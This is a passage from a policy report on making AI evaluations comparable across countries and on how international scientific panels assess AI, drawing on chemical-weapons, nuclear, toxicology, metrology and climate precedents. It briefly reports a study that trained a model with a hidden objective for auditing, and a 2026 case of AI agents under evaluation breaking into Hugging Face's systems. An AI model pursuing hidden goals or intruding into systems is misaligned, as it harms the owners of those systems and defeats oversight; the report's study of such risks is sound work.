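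The Scientific Advisory Board suggests a modest start of this kind, in which developers would report their largest training runs and the companies that rent out computing power would check the reports, using records that are hard to falsify. Checks could use more elaborate hardware once enough of the world's chips contained it, which would take several years.

Preparing data centres for inspection is more urgent than agreeing the treaty. Ehinger and Johnson's main lesson from forty years of reprocessing plants is that inspectors need to be involved while engineers are still designing the building, because equipment added later has to fit around what is already there. Belfield expects a single frontier training run in 2030 to need a data centre that draws 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Companies will have to settle the wiring of such a site years before it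 opens, and they could leave room for meters and monitors even if no government has yet agreed to use them.

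## Making results from different laboratories comparable

An AI institute with access to a model still has to persuade governments that took no part in the test that its results are reliable. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same kind of hacking tasks, and one reports that it completes 62% of them while the other reports 54%. A minister reading both reports needs to know whether one institute made a mistake or whether chance explains the gap. Chemists, nuclear inspectors and toxicologists have dealt with this problem for decades, as have the national laboratories that maintain standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt.

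### Joining the chemical weapons network

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty banning those weapons, has its own laboratory in the Netherlands, but for the most important analyses it relies on national laboratories that it has "designated" as trustworthy. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of these in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended. A decade earlier there were 19, in 15 countries (OPCW, 2016).

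To be designated by the OPCW, a laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories. It must also have taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose content the organiser knows. Its three latest grades must be three As, or two As and a B. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024) points out in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* that a laboratory can therefore miss only one chemical in three tests. With seven chemicals in each test, it has to identify at least 20 out of 21. Bekiroğlu Ataş runs Türkiye's designated laboratory, which began taking the tests in 2017 and was designated in 2024.

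For each OPCW proficiency test, one laboratory adds chemicals to samples of soil, water or solvent, and another helps evaluate the results. Participants receive these samples, along with a control and a blank, which is the same material with nothing added. They do not know which chemicals to look for, and the possibilities are practically endless. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) gives them 15 days to report and requires at least two different techniques for each identification, with all supporting data attached. Under the original scoring, laboratories gained a point for each chemical they identified correctly and lost a point for each one they missed.

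The OPCW now converts the results into letter grades. A laboratory gets an A for documenting every added chemical and a B for documenting all but one. It gets a C if it documents more than it misses, and a D if it documents fewer than half.

Laboratories that lose marks usually lose them for inadequate documentation. In the OPCW's 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped with the judging. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 got an A and eight got a B (OPCW, 2026). Seven of the laboratories with a B had named all seven chemicals but had not sent enough data to support one of them. Hungary's army laboratory also named all seven but supported none of them adequately, and got a D.

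The grades suggest that designation is a useful sign of competence. The 11 graded laboratories that were already on the list in good standing all got As. The only other A went to Slovakia's laboratory, which is not on the list. Performance also seems to have improved since the sixth test, in which none of the 20 laboratories that the OPCW could score had identified and documented every added chemical (OPCW 2000). Tests vary in difficulty, so this comparison is rough.

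In OPCW tests, missing a chemical lowers a laboratory's grade, but reporting one that could not have been in the sample means the laboratory fails. According to an OPCW poster, a false positive has far-reaching political implications, since in a real case it could mean accusing a government of breaking the treaty. Participants still reported seven false positives in one test (OPCW, 2022). An AI network would probably want to penalise missed dangers more heavily than false alarms. A retest can correct a false alarm about a model, but an institute that wrongly clears a model able to help design a pathogen may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

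A laboratory must also take a test every calendar year to stay designated, although OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) allows work on real samples to count towards keeping its status. After a poor result, the OPCW may suspend the laboratory or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. Before taking another test, the laboratory must explain in writing what went wrong and how it has fixed the problem.

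The OPCW does not name the four suspended laboratories, but the published grades suggest they are those in Japan, Poland and Romania and one of the two in India. The Japanese laboratory's last three grades were C, C and B, so it needs two As in a row to be reinstated. A network of AI institutes would find it awkward to publish such a table about its own members, but without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory is good or just well funded.

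### Splitting and disguising samples

OPCW inspectors divide a real sample into eight portions. The inspected country keeps one, the inspectors use two on site, and the other five are available for outside laboratories. The treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample sent off site for testing. An accusation therefore never depends on one government's chemists alone, and a country that disputes the result can analyse its own portion.

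The OPCW also gives the samples new codes before it sends them out. Each sample arrives with a control and a blank, in three indistinguishable containers. Proficiency tests used to be easier because the organisers said which container was the blank. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, is a practice report written under the more realistic conditions.

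The IAEA goes further and hides tests among the real work. Its Network of Analytical Laboratories consists of the agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and about two dozen others from roughly a dozen countries and the European Commission. Members include laboratories in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Japan and Brazil. After a government nominates a laboratory, the IAEA examines its methods and has it analyse trial samples, a process that usually takes years.

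When inspectors bring back wiping cloths from a nuclear plant, staff at Seibersdorf replace the names of the country and plant with a code. They screen the cloths and send material from the same place to more than one laboratory, normally in different countries. They also include some cloths that carry particles of known composition and others that are clean. The analysts cannot tell these test cloths from the real ones, so they cannot take special care with them. If a laboratory reports nuclear material on a clean cloth, the agency also learns that dust from the laboratory may be getting into its samples.

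A laboratory that does not know whose plant it is examining has little opportunity to favour a friend or harm an enemy. The IAEA also publishes target values for the uncertainty that a competent laboratory should achieve with each common method. Inspectors and plant operators can use these values to agree beforehand on how large a difference between their results is worth disputing.

Laboratories can agree on a result without establishing what it means. In 2003 analysts found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from Iran, which said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. Hardly anyone disputed the measurements, but the IAEA needed about two more years, and samples from Pakistan, to conclude that the evidence mostly supported Iran's explanation.

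### Accepting another country's safety tests

The OPCW and the IAEA choose who analyses their samples, but a pesticide maker chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its product, which gives the laboratory a reason to please its customer. In the 1970s American regulators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, which did a large share of the country's toxicology testing, had invented results, and courts later convicted several of its managers. The United States responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which prescribe how a laboratory must plan, record and store a study.

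The OECD built an international system on the same idea. Under its 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data, a member country must accept a chemical safety test from another member if the laboratory used an OECD test guideline and followed Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines, of which there are about 150, specify details such as how many rats to use and how long to dose them.

Each country has a monitoring authority that inspects its laboratories, typically every two or three years. Inspectors also pick finished studies and check whether the raw data support the report. They should be able to reconstruct the study from the records, down to who weighed which animal on which day. About once a decade, inspectors from other countries accompany the authority on inspections to check whether it carries them out properly. A Japanese regulator can therefore rely on results from a Spanish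 laboratory that no Japanese official has visited.

Countries outside the OECD can join if they pass the same review. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have done so, some for only certain types of chemicals. They must accept other members' data, and other members must accept theirs, which matters to countries that want to sell laboratory services. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and companies €309 million a year, about twice its 2010 estimate, and spared more than 30,000 laboratory animals annually. Such estimates depend on how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated, which nobody can observe.

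As with the EU's joint assessments of medicines, each government still makes its own decision. But the Good Laboratory Practice rules barely cover whether a study addresses a useful question, so a perfectly documented test can still be a poor one. In 2009 a large group of academic scientists complained that regulators relied on industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, because those studies followed the rules, while setting aside more sensitive university research that did not.

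Companies support the system because governments require the tests. A manufacturer that must submit a two-year cancer study in 40 countries would much rather pay for it once. Most governments require no tests of AI, so AI developers have no comparable testing costs to reduce. The demand for mutual acceptance would therefore have to come from the institutes, which are short of staff and computing power.

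### Agreeing when nobody knows the right answer

The organiser of a test for chemical weapons laboratories can check their answers because it knows what the samples contain. National metrology institutes, which maintain each country's units of measurement, can't be checked this way because nobody has a more accurate standard to compare theirs with. Even so, in 1999 the institutes of 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise one another's standards and calibration certificates. It now covers about 100 countries, and its public database lists roughly 25,000 kinds of measurement that the institutes can make, with the uncertainty of each.

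The evidence comes from more than a thousand exercises called key comparisons. A committee of specialists picks a quantity, and a pilot institute sends the same object, such as a set of weights, to each participant in turn. The pilot measures the object at the beginning and end to check that it has not changed on the way. Participants send in their results, with uncertainties, before they see anyone else's.

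The pilot then calculates a reference value from the participants' results. It often uses a weighted average in which each result counts in proportion to 1/u², where u is its standard uncertainty, so an institute with half the uncertainty has four times the influence. An institute could therefore gain influence by overstating its accuracy, so the pilot first looks for results that lie too far from the rest, and may use the median instead. The published report gives each institute's distance from the reference value and the uncertainty of that distance. Institutes left out of the main exercise can join a regional one, which is linked to the main exercise through the institutes that take part in both.

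An institute that does badly has to investigate why, and it may have to increase the uncertainty it publishes or withdraw the entry from the database. Reviewers from other countries also examine its quality system and its claims.

In 2019 governments stopped defining the kilogram as the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris and tied it to a constant of nature, so that any capable institute could produce a kilogram independently. When the institutes compared their kilograms, the results differed by more than their stated uncertainties justified. The institutes agreed to calibrate everyone's weights to a common "consensus value" until the differences shrink. That value might be slightly wrong, but it keeps measurements consistent between countries, which is what most customers need.

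### An agreement score for two AI institutes

Laboratories often use a simple score to judge whether two results agree:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their 95% uncertainties, the amounts by which each result could plausibly be too high or too low. If E is between −1 and 1, the uncertainties can account for the difference. If E is outside that range, at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake or understated its uncertainty.

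The invented example of the AI institutes from the start of this section shows how the score works. Each institute tests the same model on its own random sample from a large pool of hacking tasks, and the model completes 62% of one sample and 54% of the other. If random sampling is the only source of uncertainty, then U = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks in the sample.

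| Tasks per institute | U for the 62% result | U for the 54% result | √(U₁² + U₂²) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.7 points | 6.9 points | 9.6 points | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 3.1 points | 4.3 points | 1.86 |

The gap is eight points in both rows, but the results agree when each institute runs 200 tasks and disagree when each runs 1,000. They stop agreeing at about 290 tasks each. Agreement between small tests is weak evidence, because an institute that runs very few tasks will agree with almost every other institute. A network that reported only how often its members agreed would reward them for running fewer tasks.

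With 1,000 tasks, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. One institute may have let the model use more tools or make more attempts, worded the instructions better, or used a stricter grader. The formula for U leaves out all of these differences. If each institute had tried several reasonable set-ups and found that they moved the score by about 4.8 points either way, it could have combined that with the sampling uncertainty to get a total uncertainty of roughly 5.7 points. E would then fall to 1 and the institutes would agree again, but what they told the minister would be less precise, though probably more honest.

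Chance will also produce some false alarms. Two institutes with identical methods will get an E beyond 1 about one time in twenty. Ten institutes make 45 pairs, so there should be about two apparent disagreements in every round even if every member does everything right.

The formula assumes that the two samples are independent. If both institutes used the same 1,000 tasks, a difference in their results could not be due to one institute having easier tasks. They should then compare results task by task, which is a more sensitive way to find differences in method. Separate samples are more useful for checking whether a finding holds on tasks that the other institute did not choose.

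### Why a model makes a poor reference sample

Much of what these systems do needs little change for AI. Like toxicology laboratories, an institute could keep records that let an inspector reconstruct a test, including every transcript and setting. A network could withhold credit for a claim that a model is dangerous or safe until the institute supplies the supporting data. It could also make approval lapse after a year, and have two institutes test the same model before either sees the other's result.

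A proficiency test is harder to copy because nobody knows the true success rate of a frontier model. Organisers can partly solve this by building a known flaw into a model, much as the OPCW adds chemicals to soil. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. A network could use such models to test its members. Passing would show that an institute can find the kind of flaw that organisers think to plant, but it would be weaker evidence that the institute can find flaws nobody has imagined.

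The metrologists' method works without a known answer, but an average may be the wrong reference value for a dangerous ability. A skilful tester can get a model to do things that a clumsy one cannot, whereas weighing a steel cylinder more skilfully does not make it heavier. If the 62% came from the better tester, the model can complete 62% of the tasks, and averaging that result with 54% would understate its ability. For questions about what a malicious user could do with a model, the highest score that another institute can reproduce is probably the better reference. Averages make more sense for questions about ordinary behaviour, such as how often a model gives wrong medical advice to typical users.

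A developer may also update a model on its own servers between one institute's test and the next, so that the two institutes unknowingly measure different things. Developers could promise to freeze a version for the length of a comparison, and the first institute could repeat a few of its tests at the end to check that the model hasn't changed, as the pilot laboratory does in a key comparison. Open-weight models avoid the problem because every institute can hold an identical copy and confirm that the files match. This makes them a good choice for comparing laboratories, even if governments worry more about closed models.

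Test questions also become less useful once they have been used. The OPCW can publish the names of its seven chemicals after each test because the next test will contain others, and Bekiroğlu Ataş says that one or two are often missing from the reference databases. Public AI test tasks tend to end up in the training data for new models, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. Keeping a private pool of tasks helps, but an institute that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send its tasks to those servers. If ten institutes each used a different 1,000 tasks, one round would expose 10,000. Larger samples make the comparison more precise but use up the pool faster, and a good task can take a specialist days to write.

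Comparable results may still not show a buyer how well a system will work in their own setting. Crick (2026) notes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that people may use the same system with different data, workflows and degrees of human oversight. Two institutes could agree on how well a model reads X-rays from London hospitals, but a clinic in Nairobi might learn little from their results about how the model would perform on its patients.

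### Britain's Centre for AI Measurement

Britain has given part of this problem to its national metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). NPL launched its Centre for AI Measurement in November 2026. The centre has a government contract worth £10.5 million before tax from April 2026 to March 2030, or about £2.6 million a year, which is small next to the funding of Britain's AI institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the centre is to speed up the creation of testing tools, research good practice and performance measures, help companies develop assurance products, and share knowledge, including with international partners. The research is meant to focus on highly capable systems.

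NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promises more repeatable and comparable ways of assessing AI, including methods for defining what a test measures and stating its uncertainty. The launch programme included two short talks on AI measurement protocols and a panel with a deputy director of the AI Security Institute. The protocols could matter a good deal, because many disagreements like the one between 62 and 54 probably come from unrecorded details of the set-up. NPL also asked outsiders which testing problems the centre should take first, in a call for evidence that closed on 9 October.

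Neither the contract nor the launch programme commits the centre to a comparison with laboratories abroad. NPL's announcement of the centre emphasised "a distinct competitive advantage" for Britain. International comparison need not conflict with that aim, because a country also gains an advantage when its test certificates are accepted abroad. But that acceptance depends on foreign institutes being able to get the same results, which they can't establish without trying the British protocols.

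NPL is well placed to organise such a trial because it belongs to the 1999 arrangement and has decades of experience with key comparisons. It could start with one open-weight model, a private pool of tasks and a few willing institutes, each of which would submit its score and uncertainty before seeing the others'. The first round would probably produce several embarrassing disagreements, as the OPCW's early tests did, and the participants would have to decide beforehand whether to publish them.

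## Turning many assessments into one agreed finding

Even when test results are comparable, a government still has many separate reports, and someone has to combine them into a statement that experts from many countries will endorse. Climate scientists, radiation specialists and ozone experts have been doing this for decades. Their processes differ mostly in how much say governments get over the final wording, with governments having the most say at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

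### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments have joined it. In each cycle of five to seven years, it produces three main reports, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, followed by a synthesis.

A report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline for governments to approve. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects from them, considering region and gender as well as expertise. The authors, who work unpaid, write a first draft, and any expert who registers can comment on it. Governments also comment on the second draft, and they review the summary for policymakers again before the final meeting. The authors must answer every comment in writing.

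In the IPCC cycle that ended in 2023, about 780 authors wrote the three main reports and received almost 200,000 comments, or about 255 per author. Mistakes can still get through. The 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a conservation group's publication. A reviewer had questioned the passage, but it stayed in, and the IPCC did not retract it until 2010.

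At the approval meeting, delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence on a screen. Any government can propose a change, and the authors can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. Every government present has to agree to each sentence. When they can't, a smaller group negotiates, and the sentence either comes back reworded or is dropped. Single words matter because the IPCC gives some of them fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, so a delegate who wants "very" deleted is asking for a lower minimum probability.

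In 2021 governments spent two weeks going through the summary on the physical science, about 30 pages long. They accept the much longer underlying report as a whole, without rewriting it.

### Whether approval weakens the findings

The best-known complaint came in 2014 from Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation. At a meeting in Berlin, governments cut about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. They also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some developing countries feared others would use to assign them obligations. The material stayed in the full report, which few ministers will read.

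Berlin was not typical. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review usually made summaries longer, by 17 to 53% in recent reports. Summaries shrank where the politics were most sensitive and governments failed to agree. In the one summary they followed through every stage, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to written comments, and mainly to make the text clearer and more rigorous. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a word count can't show whether a warning was softened, and the passages that shrank were the ones that mattered most to negotiators.

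Scientists can also leave out content without government involvement. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. That range excluded any future acceleration of ice flow into the sea, because scientists had no agreed way to estimate it, and many readers took 59 cm as an upper limit. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from an expert workshop, charges that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The 2021 summary is some evidence against this, since governments approved a statement that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out.

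Defenders of approval argue that it binds governments to the result, because a delegation that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily call the science wrong at the next climate negotiation. This mostly works, but it has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report, and would only "note" it. Their dispute was over the verb, though, and they did not put forward rival findings.

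Approval cannot bind a government that leaves an organisation. On 7 January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains that withdrawing from a UN body means the US stops taking part in it and funding it. No American official will therefore have agreed to the next IPCC summary, although American scientists can still write chapters because observer organisations can nominate them. A group of US universities had already organised to make such nominations in 2025.

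Setting the schedule also takes time. At four meetings between January 2024 and October 2025, governments failed to agree on when the current cycle's reports should be finished. Some wanted them ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others objected that a rushed schedule would shut out experts from poorer countries.

### A radiation committee that only assesses

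The nuclear field had a purely scientific body before it had the IAEA. In 1955, amid public alarm about fallout from bomb tests, the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The committee estimates how much radiation people receive and what harm it does, but it does not carry out inspections or set exposure limits.

The General Assembly chooses the committee's member countries, currently 31, and each sends scientists. According to Pouget and colleagues, governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in a resolution. A small secretariat in Vienna supports the work. Major studies take years; the committee published its first full assessment of the 2011 Fukushima accident in 2014.

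Other organisations turn the committee's estimates into workplace rules. In 1988 the committee raised its estimates of the cancer risk from radiation, largely because of new data on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists, decides how much protection that risk requires. In 1990 it recommended cutting the dose limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. The IAEA and several partner organisations wrote the new limit into their safety standards in 1996, and governments put it into national law. This took at least eight years, but the people who estimated the risk never had to decide how much of it was acceptable. The EU's joint health assessments separate facts from value judgements in a similar way.

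Pouget and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would suit AI. They point out that radiation science is fairly stable, that the committee is small, and that it stays away from the economic benefits of nuclear technology, whereas AI changes quickly and is closely linked to economics and security. Their description fits the committee today better than the one that first met in the 1950s, when its members included the United States and the Soviet Union and its subject was the fallout from their own weapons. The two rivals still agreed on a description of the danger they were creating, which the committee published in reports in 1958 and 1962. In 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty ending tests in the atmosphere. Nobody can say how much the reports contributed, since the Cuban missile crisis and public protest also pushed governments towards a treaty.

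### Ozone panels with a treaty to serve

People often call the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels the most successful case of scientific advice to governments. The 1987 treaty controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined it, and production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. In their 2022 assessment, the panels expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040.

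Before the treaty, several governments and industry groups had published their own ozone assessments, and negotiators could pick whichever suited them. In 1986 the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and others published a single assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries. Negotiators still disagreed about what to do, but they had less reason to dispute the atmospheric chemistry.

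The treaty then required its members to review their controls at least every four years in the light of current science and technology. Expert panels must report before each review. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers substitutes. Governments choose the panels' questions but do not approve the text of their reports.

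The technology panel is the closest of these bodies to a technology assessment office. Its committees of engineers, chemists and doctors work out whether an industry can do without a particular chemical, and by when. If a country wants to keep making CFCs for asthma inhalers, for example, a committee checks whether patients have an adequate alternative and recommends how many tonnes to allow. The treaty's members then decide. The original agreement would only have halved CFC use by the end of the century. After the panels reported in 1989, governments agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline forward to 1996.

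Many of the experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals. This is a conflict of interest, but outsiders often do not know whether a new refrigerant will corrode a compressor. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that companies had little reason to share such knowledge before the treaty, because admitting that a substitute worked would only have invited regulation. Once controls were coming anyway, their engineers gained from solving the problem together. Companies selling rival substitutes could also catch one another's exaggerations.

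The panels had several advantages that an AI panel lacks. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them stood to profit from the replacements. The technology panel's questions were narrow enough to answer. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Above all, governments had already agreed to cut the chemicals and needed to know how fast they could do it.

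Expert advice did not settle every disagreement. American strawberry and tomato growers wanted to keep using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, and the dispute over exemptions became so serious that the Montreal Protocol's members had to hold an extra meeting in March 2004.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. More than 100 experts worked on it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

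A yearly report turned out to be too slow, so the team added shorter "Key Updates" on particular subjects, as PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains. It published two, in October and November 2025.

Governments have a small part in producing the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated people to its advisory panel, but the report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". The British government set the procedures and gave the chair full editorial control. Panel members can record a dissent, as Ireland's representative did in objecting that the interim version's tone was "excessively negative".

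Pouget and colleagues admired the interim report but listed its limits. It covered only general-purpose AI and only its risks, although many countries care at least as much about the benefits. The governments involved were mostly from rich countries. The writers used only published sources, so they could not draw on what AI companies know about their unreleased models.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

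In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN presented the two as a way to promote sustainable development and narrow digital divides, a much wider purpose than Bletchley's. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it cannot recommend policies. It also cannot cover military uses, whereas the radiation committee began by studying the fallout from weapons.

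The secretary-general picked 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, China and Germany have two each. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list for a three-year term by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

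Britain's delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes a short version. The text represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. This standard is much easier to meet than the IPCC's, which is one reason the panel could finish in about three months. The members first convened in March, met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, and published on 1 July.

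The preliminary report covers topics from farming to child safety. In it, the members acknowledged that they could not say whether AI's gains on individual tasks would raise productivity across economies, or how much AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. They also found little evidence on whether existing AI rules work. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

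The panel can also publish briefs on urgent subjects, and it produced its first quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its assessment on 21 September, the same day as the national leaders' call for control of frontier AI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's summary of the findings, reports that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to do so. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

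Governments would probably not have approved that brief line by line within a few months, since the American government would have had to agree to each sentence about an American company. The panel could publish because nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. Its speed also had a drawback, since the version released in September was an unedited advance copy.

A panel that is independent of governments can still be influenced by others. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), a British newspaper article, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. The members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but this does not address influence through funding. A fixed UN budget for the panel would address the allegation better than any declaration.

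### What Geneva did with the findings

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. António Guterres had already told governments at the report's launch that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, spoke less confidently in an interview before the conference, asking whether the UN's member states would act (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026).

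They have not moved far. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that about 170 countries attended and that the conference called for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of AI governance. Few governments would object to that. In September, the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary. They found some common ground, including on protecting children, but noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

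The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, but governments do not have to do anything with them. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister complained that scientists and diplomats were working separately, "with no structured way to talk to one another". They wanted a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations set up before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

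The co-chairs of that meeting, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have the harder task of seeking agreement on priority areas for international AI governance in time for a UN review in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation points out in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the broad membership that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues add in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that much will depend on the next secretary-general.

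The ozone panels did better partly because they had a client with decisions to make. IPS's *Embracing the Innovation Imperative* (2025) had suggested giving the AI scientific panel such a client by attaching it to an international AI agency, which would use its analysis and monitor the industry's safeguards. The UN created the panel without the agency, so the panel's readers are governments that have not yet agreed on what to decide.

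### One report or several

| Body | Time to produce a report | Who settles the text | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Five to seven years per cycle | Authors; governments must also agree to the summary | Approve the outline and every line of the summary |
| UN radiation committee | Often several years | Scientists from 31 countries | Send scientists and data, comment on drafts |
| Montreal Protocol panels | Full assessment every four years, more frequent technical reports | The experts | Set questions, then decide on controls |
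| International AI Safety Report | About a year, with shorter updates | The chair | Nominate advisers, who comment |
| UN panel on AI | Three months for the first report, then yearly | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Appoint members, hear the findings |

An IPCC cycle looks far too slow for AI. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At the slower rate, AI systems could handle tasks about 380 times as long at the end of a five-year cycle as at the start. Even between yearly reports, task length would grow to between three and eight times what it was. These rates may not last, but they would have to fall a great deal before line-by-line approval of a long document made sense.

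Pouget and colleagues argue that no single process can be fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government. A wide scope gives poorer countries a reason to take part, but it slows the work and gives participants more to disagree about. Peer-reviewed research is the most reliable source, but it lags behind what companies know. Involving governments in the drafting makes them more likely to accept the result but may also weaken its conclusions.

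They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce one over several years, through a broad process modelled on the IPCC's, with governments deeply involved. A separate organisation would publish the other, a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, and scientists would control it. They considered three hosts for the yearly report. The network of AI institutes had technical knowledge but few members and an uncertain future. The OECD had a strong record of yearly reports, but many countries see it as a rich countries' club, and China was unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent of governments but often has to raise money project by project.

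The two reports would have only light ties, such as a memorandum of understanding or some shared advisers, because the faster report would be delayed if it had to wait for the other. A report can also be influential without any formal connection. The British government's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change informed the UN's work mainly because it was good.

When several ozone assessments competed, governments could choose the one they liked. Under this plan, a government that dislikes a warning in one AI report could likewise quote a milder passage from the other. The danger is smaller than it was in the 1980s, because neither report would belong to a country defending its own industry. It would still help if each team published its reasons for disagreeing with the other.

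Against this advice, the UN set up a fast panel led by scientists, with no government approval, which resembles the radiation committee more than the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely technical process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and fail to win governments' commitment. The September brief suggests that the first fear was exaggerated, but the second looks justified so far. There are now two quick, independent reports on AI, one chaired by Bengio and the other co-chaired by him, and no government has agreed to any of the text in either.

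A small version of the IPCC process might fix this, but copying it in full would not. In 2021 governments approved about two pages of the climate summary a day. At that pace, a two-day Dialogue could approve about four pages of findings and leave the panel's own report untouched. But consensus lets one government block everything, and the United States has already voted against appointing the panel's members. A duty to reply would be harder to block. Each willing government could state in writing which findings it accepts and what it will do about them, much as EU countries must explain how they took a joint health assessment into account.

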